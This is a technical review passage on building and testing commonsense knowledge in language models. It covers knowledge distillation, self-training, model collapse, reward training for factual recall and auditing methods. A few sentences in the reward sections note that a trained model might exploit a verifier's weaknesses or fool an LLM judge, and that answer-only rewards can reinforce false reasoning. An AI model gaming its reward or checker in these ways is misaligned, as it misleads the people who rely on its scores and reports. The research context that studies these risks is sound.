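The lightest filter is clearly worthwhile, since most of the triples it removes are bad and those that remain are already more accurate than the human-written collection. Moving from the third cutoff to the strictest discards about nine acceptable triples for every bad one, which makes sense only if errors are especially harmful or there are more triples than needed.

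Some of the rejected triples contained an odd event, such as "X has a fire in the bath". Others paired an event and a result that make sense separately but not together, such as "X cannot find his shirt" and "X is wearing a shirt". A critic must evaluate the event and result together to catch the second kind of error.

A filter might also keep only safe, repetitive statements. West and colleagues checked for this by removing triples that shared too much wording with others about the same event and relation. About 68% of the unfiltered collection remained, compared with 80% of the most strictly filtered one. They suggest that GPT-3 may use stock phrases when it makes mistakes. However, the test would miss statements that express the same idea in different words.

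### A student that beat its teacher

The student model was GPT-2 XL, which has about a hundredth as many weights as the largest GPT-3. The models completed 1,000 event-relation pairs from the ATOMIC-2020 test set, and people judged the completions.

| Model | Training triples | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | None, only worked examples | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | ATOMIC-2020 | 81.5% |
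| GPT-2 XL | ATOMIC-10x, unfiltered | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | ATOMIC-10x, second cutoff | 82.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | ATOMIC-10x, strictest filter | 87.5% |

The best student model beat GPT-3 by 14 points, but the GPT-3 model was probably less than a hundred times larger, because the comparison followed the same procedure used to collect the knowledge, in which Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, wrote the completions.

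Even without the filter, the student did about five points better than its teacher. West and colleagues suggest that it benefited from specialising in one type of knowledge and that it did not pick up some of GPT-3's mistakes. The strictest filter added another nine points, although it removed more than half of the training data. This additional gain depends on the human judgements used to train the critic.

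The later system in *NovaCOMET* (West, Bras and colleagues) accepts relations in any wording, so it can be applied directly to reasoning tasks.

### I2D2: training a model on its own statements

*I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a weak model could improve by training on its own filtered output. The model, GPT-2 XL, had to write generics, but without help it tends to repeat itself or drift into stories. A program therefore supplied openings such as "A bicycle has", often with "typically" or "generally" in front, for 39,000 everyday things and goals. To keep the sentences short, the program also limited each continuation to at most one function word, such as "in" or "of", and allowed no connecting words, such as "although".

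GPT-2 XL wrote ten continuations for each of 1.6 million openings, producing about 16 million statements. The researchers trained a critic on human labels for about 12,000 statements and used it to remove false and garbled statements. They then trained GPT-2 XL on the statements that passed, had it write a new set, and repeated the process.

| Stage | Statements judged true, before filtering |
|---|---|
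| With the writing rules only | 45% |
| After one round of training on its own output | 58% |
| After two rounds | 62% |

These rates are for concepts set aside for testing, so the model had learned something that carried over to new concepts. Bhagavatula and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their computing resources were limited. They expected further rounds to help less.

People accepted just over 90% of a sample from Gen-A-tomic, the final filtered collection. They accepted 76% of a sample from GenericsKB, a collection mined from text, and 82% of the statements from an instruction-trained GPT-3. But no critic had filtered the GPT-3 statements, so it is fairer to compare them with the unfiltered statements from GPT-2 XL, of which people accepted 62%. GPT-3 produced acceptable statements more often than GPT-2 XL, and I2D2's lead over GPT-3 comes from the critic.

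I2D2 doesn't show that a model can improve its common sense entirely by itself, because people supplied the labels and writing rules, and GPT-3 supplied many of the starting concepts. GPT-2 XL could already write the statements it trained on, so the training mainly made acceptable statements more likely. It may also have made the model more cautious, favoring statements like "A board game can be fun", which are true but add little to a knowledge base.

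### Turning triples into practice questions

A model that writes good triples won't necessarily answer questions better, so Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020) converted knowledge bases into multiple-choice questions in *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*. Their program turns (losing weight, used for, being healthier) into the question "losing weight is for" with the right answer "being healthier". It takes two wrong answers from other triples with the same relation, in this case "embedded software" and "buying things in store". It rejects a candidate if the knowledge base lists it as a correct answer or if the head of the triple it came from shares an important word with the question.

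The model completes the sentence with each option and gives it a score S, the average log-probability of its tokens. Training then minimises

loss = (1/m) × Σ_i max(0, η − S_right + S_i)

Here m is the number of options, the sum covers the wrong ones, and η is the margin by which the right answer should outscore each wrong one, usually 1. With η = 1, if the right answer scores −1.5 and a wrong one −2.0, the wrong one adds 0.5 to the sum. A wrong answer that scores −3.0 adds nothing, because the gap of 1.5 is larger than the margin.

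Ma and colleagues made 535,000 training questions from ATOMIC and 157,000 from a combination of ConceptNet and other databases. They also trained RoBERTa on the same facts written as plain sentences. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on five question sets, including aNLI, in which the model chooses the more plausible explanation of how a story got from its beginning to its end.

| Training material | aNLI | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | SocialIQA | WinoGrande |
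|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 45.0% | 67.6% | 47.3% | 57.5% |
| ATOMIC, plain sentences | 62.9% | 43.8% | 65.8% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| ATOMIC, questions | 70.8% | 64.2% | 72.1% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| ConceptNet and others, plain sentences | 65.3% | 57.3% | 67.2% | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| ConceptNet and others, questions | 70.0% | 67.9% | 72.0% | 54.8% | 59.4% |
| The test's own training questions | 85.6% | 78.5% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.3% |

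None of the practice questions came from the tests, but CommonsenseQA is based on ConceptNet and SocialIQA on ATOMIC. The fairest results are therefore those where the test is unrelated to the source of the practice questions, such as the 19-point gain on CommonsenseQA from ATOMIC questions and the 4.5-point gain on PIQA. The gain on WinoGrande was only about two points.

Training on the ATOMIC facts as plain sentences improved accuracy only on SocialIQA and lowered it on the other four sets. Much of the benefit of the questions must therefore come from practice in choosing between answers. But only the questions include wrong options, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

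Automatically generated questions are often faulty. When people tried a sample, they chose the intended answer only about 80% of the time. Keeping only the questions that were difficult for a model reduced CommonsenseQA accuracy after ATOMIC training from 64.2% to 46.4%. Many of these questions had more than one right answer.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *CAR*, tried the same method with ATOMIC-10x. The table shows average accuracy on the five question sets.

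| Source of the practice questions | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| ATOMIC | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| ATOMIC-10x, unfiltered | 63.3% | 71.4% |
| ATOMIC-10x, strict critic cutoff (0.9) | 63.1% | 71.2% |
| ATOMIC with Wang and colleagues' improvements | 67.6% | 73.9% |

Machine-written knowledge provided most of the benefit of human-written knowledge, but its greater volume did not help. Filtering made almost no difference, although it had improved West and colleagues' student model by nine points. This may be because the two tasks differ. A student that learns to write triples will copy false ones, whereas a doubtful "right" answer in a practice question may still be better than two random alternatives.

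Wang and colleagues blame the weaker results on vague GPT-3 answers that suit many events, so options meant to be wrong are also right. Their own check offers little support for this explanation, because experts found such options in slightly fewer questions when ATOMIC-10x triples were added to ATOMIC (42.7%) than with ATOMIC alone (45.7%). They reduced the share of such questions to 22.7% by rejecting options from similar situations. For example, they would not use "have a drink", from an event at a casino, as a wrong answer about a bar, because both are places of entertainment. They also added more general versions of the events.

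### What happens when models keep training on model output

West and colleagues passed text from teacher to student only once. If each new model learns from the previous model's text, the results can get steadily worse, a process called model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small model, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation of every 64-token passage. The next model trained on those continuations and wrote its own, and so on.

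Later models became worse at predicting real articles. They wrote more text that was highly probable under the first model, along with some strange text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the decline was minor.

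Rare knowledge disappears first because each generation sees only a sample of what the last one could have written. If a statement makes up a share q of the text, the chance that it is missing from n sampled statements is

P(missing) = (1 − q)^n

A statement that makes up one in 10,000 of a model's outputs has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 10,000. If it is missing, later models trained only on that sample or copies of it can't recover it. This could affect unusual customs and exceptions to generics, as well as obvious facts, which are also rare in text because of reporting bias.

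In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) repeated the experiment for ten generations with different amounts of new human text. Each generation started from OPT-125m's original weights. Perplexity on human text (lower is better) was 47 at the start.

| Training text in each generation | Perplexity after ten generations | Rare words still in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 102 | 59% |
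| 10% human text | 68 | 69% |
| 30% human text | 56 | 81% |
| 50% human text | 52 | 89% |

Human text stopped the decline but didn't fully restore the starting quality. This helps to reconcile claims that seem to conflict, because keeping real data can prevent a runaway decline and still leave some loss. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it avoids collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model is still worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), a study of image models, cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even with mixed data.

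Filtering can help or harm, depending on the filter. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that choosing synthetic data with a verifier can prevent collapse. But when Le kept only the half of the output with the highest model probability, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. A model's own probabilities may be good enough to rank statements once, but filtering with them is dangerous in repeated training because they favour common wording every time.

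Le also tested facts directly, using 2,000 invented people who each lived in one of 50 cities. When 30% of the text was new and the facts never changed, models that restarted from the original weights gave the correct city for 19% of the people in later generations. Models that kept the previous generation's weights got 65% right, compared with 55% for models that restarted but trained only on new, accurate text. But when people moved between generations, the models that kept their weights gave many more outdated answers. Common sense changes slowly, so continuing to train the same model may work better for common sense than for news or addresses.

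These experiments are weak evidence against a single round of distillation from a stronger teacher with a human-trained critic, but they apply more to a long series of I2D2-style rounds. I2D2's fixed list of concepts would keep every concept in the data, but less common facts about each one could still disappear. Increasing model and data size can make collapse worse, according to earlier work reviewed in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

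### Whether the gains survive with current models

The gains from harvested triples and practice questions were measured on GPT-2, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all with fewer than 2 billion weights, and there is little direct evidence for newer models. The closest recent test is *Com²* (2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on examples of complex commonsense reasoning. Both improved significantly on the main test, but on a harder set they did worse than models built to reason at length. Because *Com²* used reasoning problems for training, its results don't show whether plain harvested statements would help. Part of the gain may also have come from learning to handle questions with several correct answers.

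Gains from harvested facts may be smaller today. The strongest models already store nearly all of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and they probably cover everyday facts at least as well. Early ChatGPT averaged 70.2% on Wang and colleagues' five question sets without practice questions, close to the 73.9% of their best trained model. Distillation still makes sense for small models that have to run cheaply, and a teacher's reasoning may be as useful to them as its facts. *Symbolic chain-of-thought distillation* reports that students with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights benefited from training on a much larger model's written reasoning.

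### New knowledge or better access to old knowledge

A model may score higher after training because it learned new facts, became able to produce facts it already encoded, or learned the test format. A student model trained by a stronger teacher can improve in all three ways. GPT-2 XL's rise from 45.1% to 87.5% is probably due in large part to practice with the triple format, since it started with no examples. When a model trains on its own statements, as in I2D2, new facts are the least likely explanation.

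*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses a design that can help separate these effects, though its questions are encyclopaedic. It first identifies which facts a model already knows, then trains the model either on known facts only or on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. It also tests the model on well-known facts left out of the training, to see whether learning unfamiliar facts makes the model start getting familiar ones wrong.

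A commonsense version could sort harvested statements in the same way, by testing the model on each one in several wordings before training. One copy of the model would then train on the statements the model already got right and another on the rest, with the same question format for both. If the first copy improves as much as the second on new questions, the benefit comes from better access to existing knowledge or from practice with the format. Rewarding the model for correct recall might then work as well, without a large collection of new facts. If only the second copy improves, and mainly on questions that depend on its training statements, training has probably added new knowledge.

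## Training a model to recall its own knowledge

A model that has already learned a fact may need practice recalling it more than it needs to see the fact again. Researchers can provide this practice by rewarding the model when the knowledge it generates leads to a correct answer, without writing out that knowledge for it. If this works, it should reduce recall failures.

The method is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The score is called the reward. In a common version, the model attempts each question several times, and training compares each attempt's reward r_k with the average:

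advantage of attempt k = r_k − average reward for the question

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average score is 0.25, so the advantage is 0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Rainier and Crystal

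*Rainier* (Liu, Hallinan and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to common sense. Rainier is a small T5 model that writes statements to be given to another model, UnifiedQA, along with the question. In the first stage of training, Rainier learned to imitate statements written by a version of GPT-3 about 16 times its size. In the second, it wrote its own statements and received a reward based on how they changed the answers of UnifiedQA, whose weights stayed fixed.

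The reward uses a margin m, which is UnifiedQA's score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one:

reward = ½ × [tanh(m with the statement) − tanh(m without it)]

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. If a statement moves the margin from −1 to 1, it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the reward is 0.76. Moving the margin from 1 to 3 is an equally large change, but the answer was already right, so the reward is only 0.12. A statement that turns a right answer into a wrong one has a negative reward. A penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model keeps the statements fluent.

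For a riddle about what causes bad breath and frightens blood-suckers, Rainier generated the statement "Garlic is a strong-smelling food", which corrected UnifiedQA's answer. As in generated knowledge prompting, UnifiedQA answers the question once with each of several statements, and the program keeps the answer with the highest confidence.

*Crystal* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) trained a single model to write the statements and use them. After a similar first stage, training alternated between rewarding useful statements and teaching the model to answer using them. For the question "What comes from cows?", Crystal wrote "Cows produce milk" and chose "nutritious fluid", while a model trained only to answer questions chose "pork".

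The table shows average accuracy. For Crystal, it gives the largest version, with 11 billion weights.

| System and question sets | No written knowledge | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainier, 5 sets used in training | 55.1% | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| Rainier, 4 new sets | 39.6% | 40.7% | 41.5% |
| Crystal, 10 sets used in training | 82.5% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| Crystal, 15 new sets | 76.8% | – | 80.4% |

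Training with rewards added 3.4 points to Rainier's result on the familiar sets but only 0.8 on the new ones. It added about half a point to Crystal's result on familiar sets, so most of Crystal's gain there came from the first stage, which used GPT-3's statements and could have taught it new facts. When Liu and colleagues skipped Rainier's first stage, its statements lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy to 53.7%. So neither system clearly shows a model learning to recall what it already knew.

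Rainier's statements were slightly more useful than GPT-3's on the familiar sets, where GPT-3's raised accuracy to 59.5%, but clearly less useful on the new sets, where accuracy with GPT-3's was 45.0%. Rainier's statements also helped four other answering models, including one about four times its size, so Rainier had not simply learned to exploit UnifiedQA's quirks.

Three experts rated the Rainier statements that UnifiedQA used for its final answers. They considered 64% factually correct and 25% false, and could not decide on the rest. Of the statements that had corrected an answer, they considered 84% helpful. These ratings describe the finished model, so they don't show whether the reward stage made its statements more or less accurate.

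Experts examined how 100 of Crystal's statements related to its answers. They found that 34% supported the answer in a non-trivial way and another 19% merely paraphrased the question and answer. The rest were mostly on topic but gave no reason for the answer. Crystal could also write a useful fact and then give an answer that contradicted it. For example, it wrote that an anemometer measures wind speed and direction, then answered that the device measures air pressure.

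### Rewarding recall in a reasoning model

Reasoning models learn to think before answering mainly through rewards on mathematics and programming, so they may be worse at thinking in ways that help them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt's *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, from February 2026, tested this on trivia and real search queries. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised recall by 0.8 percentage points on average across four models. Forcing the three open models to skip thinking lowered recall by 6.9 points, although the smallest model lost less than one point.

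Ma and Hewitt then trained gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. An answer that exactly matched the reference received a reward of 1, and a longer answer that contained the reference received 0.5. Other answers received 0, and a formatting error reduced the reward by 0.1. The reward did not depend on the model's reasoning.

The table gives an exact-match score and a lenient score. Exact match accepts only the reference wording. For the lenient score, a second model extracts the response's final answer, and a program checks whether that answer contains the reference.

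| Test set | Exact match, before → after | Lenient measure, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions combining facts) | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 71.5% → 74.5% | – |

Exact match rose much more than the lenient measure, probably because the model learned to give just the name or date. The lenient gains are better evidence of recall, though the one on SimpleQA is small enough to be chance. StrategyQA is the closest of these sets to common sense because its questions require unstated steps. One asks whether mixed martial arts comes entirely from the games of the Roman Colosseum. Ma and Hewitt measured the 3-point gain on StrategyQA's training questions, which the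 model had not trained on, because the set's test portion is small.

The rewards did more than give the model good examples. When Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b on its own reasoning from successful attempts, it reached only 63.8% on TriviaQA by the lenient measure.

However, the reasoning did not clearly improve. It became slightly longer, but the trained model often just stated the right answer sooner. Before training, the model first named Rabindranath Tagore as the author of *Plain Tales from the Hills*, then settled on "Abdul Hamid". After training, its entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

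### Rewarding direct recall

If rewards don't improve the reasoning itself, they might also work without any reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. The models had to answer factual questions immediately and as briefly as possible. A larger model judged the answers, and each correct one earned a reward of 1.

The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so that the models could not score well by repeating answers learned in training. A program found similar questions, and a language model checked whether they were about the same fact. The table shows accuracy before and after training. PopQA contains questions about both well-known and obscure subjects.

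| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

A large Qwen model, with 72 billion weights, also improved, from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Ordinary training on the correct answers produced most of the gain on PopQA, but at most 2.6 points on Natural Questions. Scores on SimpleQA did not improve, probably because the models were so rarely right that they had almost no successful attempts to learn from.

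Some of the measured gain may come from clearer answers. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, which is good evidence that the models had not learned to fool it. But it wrongly rejected 11 answers from before training and only 5 from after. In these samples, accuracy rose from 45% to 59% by the judge's ratings, but only from 56% to 64% by people's. The samples are too small to correct the main results, but they suggest that recall improved less than the table shows.

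To see whether training had helped the models recall stored knowledge or taught them new facts, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. On Natural Questions items that the models had originally answered wrongly, the trained models were right about 52% of the time if the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and about 84% of the time if it had appeared in at least 65. When it had never appeared, the trained models still got 6–13% right.

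The researchers also counted how often at least one of several attempts was right. One or two attempts after training did about as well as 16 to 32 before it, but with 256 attempts the models did nearly as well before training as after. Training had therefore mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce. This is strong evidence that training did not add the tested facts, since it never included them. The evidence that the models knew every answer they could eventually produce is weaker, because in 256 attempts a model could easily guess a year or a country by luck.

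The most useful training questions were those that a model had failed in all 128 samples. Training on these alone produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for an equal number of questions that it usually answered correctly. During training, the model occasionally answered one of these hard questions correctly. When only one of the five attempts at a question succeeds, that attempt has an advantage of 0.8, so training strongly reinforces it.

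### Separating recall from reasoning

Another approach trains the model to label which parts of its thinking are recalled facts. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write solutions to training questions and label each step as memory or reasoning. GPT-4o rewrote each memory step as a question, answered it, and put the answer back into the solution. The researchers then trained smaller models on the solutions, with special tokens before each step to mark its type. The training was supervised and used no rewards.

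With this method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.3% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 75.4% after ordinary training on the question set. Training on the same GPT-4o solutions gave 78.3% without markers and 79.5% with markers in shuffled positions. Correct marker placement therefore accounts for about 3 of the 7 points gained. The rest seems to come from GPT-4o's text and the extra tokens the model processes. On StrategyQA, the model scored 78.0% with correct markers and 75.9% with shuffled ones.

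GPT-4o wrote the facts in the training text, so the method may have taught the model new facts as well as improving its access to those it already knew. The method's main advantage may be that it makes errors easier to inspect. GPT-4o attributed 78% of the remaining CommonsenseQA errors to reasoning and 22% to memory, but the boundary between the two is unclear. One question the model got wrong asked where a revolving door serves as a security measure. The model recalled that department stores have revolving doors and chose "department store", but the right answer was "bank". Jin and colleagues count this as a reasoning error, although the model also never recalled that banks use these doors for security.

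### Whether this would work for common sense

Both 2026 studies of rewards for recall used questions with short reference answers. A commonsense question such as "What is an oven used for?" has several good answers, and a program that checks for "baking" would give "roasting" no reward. Even with factual questions, when Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, Llama's gain on Natural Questions fell from 16 points to 2.

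*DARL* (2026) argues more generally that people can't design reliable checkers for varied language whose meaning depends on context. *RLPR* (2025) needs no checker because its reward is the probability the model assigns to a reference answer. For commonsense questions, this would still favour the reference answer over other acceptable ones. A language model could judge free-form answers instead, but it would also reward misconceptions it shares with the model being trained.

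Rainier and Crystal both used multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark. But a model that learns to choose "baking" from a list may not become better at listing the uses of an oven. The car wash requests could also be used for training, because their answers are easy to check and a model can easily overlook the relevant fact. Training on such requests could test whether a model learns from rewards to recall an obstacle without being asked about it.

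The gains on encyclopaedic facts may also overstate the gains possible on commonsense knowledge. Strong models can already state most everyday facts when asked directly, and questions that a model always answers correctly provide no training signal. Improvement is more likely on unusual objects, local customs and facts that a question only implies.

### How a false statement can earn a reward

A reward based only on the answer can reinforce false statements. For example, a question might ask whether a cool box or a picnic basket keeps drinks colder. The statement "A cool box makes its own ice" is false, but it could lead the answering model to choose the cool box. Under Rainier's formula, it would receive the same reward as a true statement with the same effect.

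*ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about pictures. When asked about the forces between two pairs of magnets, the model chose the right option even though it had said that one pair attracted when it actually repelled. Rewarding only the answer would have made the false description more likely.

False facts tend to lower the reward. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. On one set of factual questions, 41.4% of attempts with only correct facts reached the right answer, compared with 26.4% of attempts with at least one false fact. But the gap was smaller when they compared attempts at the same question, as reinforcement learning often does, so training may discourage false facts only weakly.

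Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found that rewarding only the answer made false reasoning more common in small models. Their models answered questions about a supplied passage, so a checker could compare every sentence of the reasoning with the text. In their method, when the final answer is right, each supported sentence gets a reward of 1 and each unsupported one gets −1. The method also cuts off the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there, so that training can compare a good and a bad continuation. It improved answer accuracy by an average of 7.3 points over the best alternative. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) likewise combines a reward for the answer with one for each step that the evidence supports.

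When a model recalls facts from its parameters, there is no passage to check them against, but a separate fact-checker could check them instead. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that keeping only attempts whose stated facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on one question set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on another. A verifier such as Vera could check commonsense statements. The reward would also have to depend on whether the answer is correct, or the model could be rewarded for true but useless statements such as "Car washes use water". People would also need to check samples during training, since the model might learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, such as its poor handling of negation.

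## Finding the systematic errors in extracted common sense

People who check extracted statements usually count how many are true. That count can be high even when a whole class of statements is wrong or missing, such as statements about what animals can't do or how people live in Egypt. Filters often leave these systematic errors in place because the model that scores the statements may have the same gaps as the model that generated them. Auditors can find these errors only by checking different parts of the collection separately and asking more than one question about each statement.

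### Designing the audit

The first sample should be random and come from the finished collection, since the top-ranked statements are usually better than the rest. Suppose people accept 85 of 100 statements. Another 100 would give a slightly different figure, and the Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If people accept a share p of n statements, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

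where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table shows the result for an acceptance rate of 85% and three sample sizes.

| Statements judged | Statements accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 77–91% |
| 400 | 340 | 81–88% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 83–87% |

Two collections that score 85% and 90% on samples of 100 statements each could easily be equally accurate. Having three people judge each statement makes the labels more reliable, but each sample still contains only 100 statements.

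A small random sample can also miss a systematic error. If an error affects 2% of the collection, there is a 40% chance that a sample of 100 contains at most one example, which is too few to reveal a pattern. The researcher should therefore draw extra samples from each relation, language or country where such errors might occur. Those samples should stay out of the overall acceptance rate unless each group is weighted by its share of the collection.

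At least two people should judge each statement independently. The usual agreement score, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges who each accept 90% of the statements would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88%, kappa (κ) is only 0.33. Kappa is often low when judges accept nearly everything, so the researcher should report the plain percentage as well. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), a study of event plausibility, asked students to judge from people's occupations which pairs would look alike in a photograph. Kappa was 0.41, but a measure less sensitive to lopsided answers gave 0.75.

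Hidden test items help catch careless judges. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed five statements with known answers into each set and required judges to label at least four correctly. Someone guessing at random would pass 19% of the time. Requiring at least nine correct out of ten would reduce this to about 1%.

Judges also need an "unjudgeable" option, or they will guess when a statement is vague or concerns a custom they don't know. If they call 78 of 100 statements true, 12 false and 10 unjudgeable, the acceptance rate is 87% of the statements they could judge but 78% of the whole sample. Reporting both figures prevents a vague collection from looking accurate. If the unjudgeable statements come mainly from one country, the audit probably needs different judges.

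Truth, relevance and novelty need separate questions. "Guests attend weddings" is true but says nothing about Egyptian weddings in particular. To check novelty, a program can compare each statement with existing knowledge bases and with the rest of the collection. New statements should have their own acceptance rate, because a false statement is less likely to be in an existing knowledge base. Suppose 60 of 100 statements are already in ConceptNet and all of them are true, while 25 of the 40 new ones are true. The overall acceptance rate is 85%, but the rate for new statements is only 63%.

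### Negative facts

Because of reporting bias, text seldom mentions that lions don't live in the ocean. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Say What You Mean!*, tested models on such facts using 4,000 ConceptNet triples, half true and half false. For the false triple (lion, located at, ocean), they asked each model whether lions live in the ocean. In a separate task, they gave it the triple's three parts as keywords and asked for a short factual sentence. The model should have written that lions don't live in the ocean, but models often wrote that they do.

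The table shows the results with one positive and one negative worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Correct "no" answers | Correct negative sentences | Correct positive sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion weights | 81.0% | 15.9% | 97.5% |
| Codex | 81.7% | 38.0% | 96.6% |
| InstructGPT, second version | 86.1% | 48.7% | 92.9% |
| InstructGPT, third version | 81.3% | 58.1% | 95.1% |
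| ChatGPT, early 2023 | 82.0% | 69.8% | 89.8% |

A program marked the sentences by looking for words such as "not" and "unable", and its results matched people's judgments in 95 of 100 cases. The models therefore had much of the negative knowledge but didn't use it when generating text. One cause seems to be that some words often appear together. For example, "birds" and "worms" often appear in the same sentence, and models generated the claim that worms can eat birds. Three of the best models did worse on false triples whose words appear together very often, although they did best on true triples of that kind.

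More examples helped. With five examples of each type, ChatGPT wrote 78.4% of the negative sentences correctly. When Chen and colleagues added up to ten more negative examples, InstructGPT kept improving on negative facts without getting worse on positive ones. Codex's accuracy on negative sentences rose from 38.0% to 53.7% when it first wrote a related fact, such as where lions do live. But it also denied more true facts, and its accuracy on positive sentences fell from 96.6% to 92.9%.

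These error rates don't apply to a whole collection of extracted statements, because the researchers supplied the false pairs. A model asked where lions live is unlikely to suggest the ocean. The risk of false statements is greatest when a program chooses the concept and the relation in advance and no true answer fits, for example when it asks what a stone desires.

An auditor can look for this error by turning each statement into a yes/no question for the same model. If the model wrote that worms can eat birds but then answers that they can't, the statement needs review. Deleting every such statement automatically would also remove many true ones. With ten examples, ChatGPT answered correctly for 81.5% of the true triples and 85.7% of the false ones. At those rates, deletion would remove 167 true statements and 86 false ones from a collection of 900 true and 100 false. Fewer true statements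 might be lost in practice, since the test used difficult triples.

Current models still have trouble with negation, though the newest evidence comes from a different test. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid would be a good answer. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, they repeated the original answer. Six open models changed theirs in 29% to 63% of cases.

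Those open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models process negation. The word "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens an alternative of the same type that the model tends to produce, such as Paris. If the original answer has enough support, the model still repeats it.

The result suggests that asking "Where do lions not live?" is a poor way to collect negative facts. The question also has endless useless answers, such as desks and cars. It is safer to choose places that someone might plausibly suggest and ask about each one separately. The result doesn't show how often a current chatbot would write that lions live in the ocean, because the test questions covered facts, logic puzzles and pictures rather than everyday knowledge, and people rarely ask questions like "What isn't the capital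 of Spain?"

The wording of these checks also affects their results. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly between negation with a prefix, as in "improbable", and negation with the word "not". A statement that passes in one form but fails in the other shouldn't count as verified.

### Culture and language

A statement can also be true of a different culture from the intended one, or not specific to any culture. In a study from January 2026, Tonga and colleagues used GPT-4o to collect common sense about China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. They covered 65 subjects, from breakfast to inheritance, and prompted the model in English and in each country's language.

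GPT-4o first wrote if-then statements with five relations, such as what a person would probably do next. A program then prompted it to fill in the steps between the two actions and continue the sequence, and repeated this three times. When a new action closely resembled an existing one, the program used the latter, which joined the statements into chains. Removing duplicates and malformed statements left 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the other languages.

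Two native judges per country checked the statements from 50 chains in each language. They decided whether each statement was correct, whether it was specific to the country, and whether each chain made sense as a whole.

| Country and language | Culturally relevant | Correct | Coherent chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 40.0% | 96.6% | 82.9% |
| China, English | 80.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% |
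| China, Chinese | 59.1% | 85.2% | 59.9% |
| Egypt, English | 56.9% | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4% | 82.8% | 89.9% |
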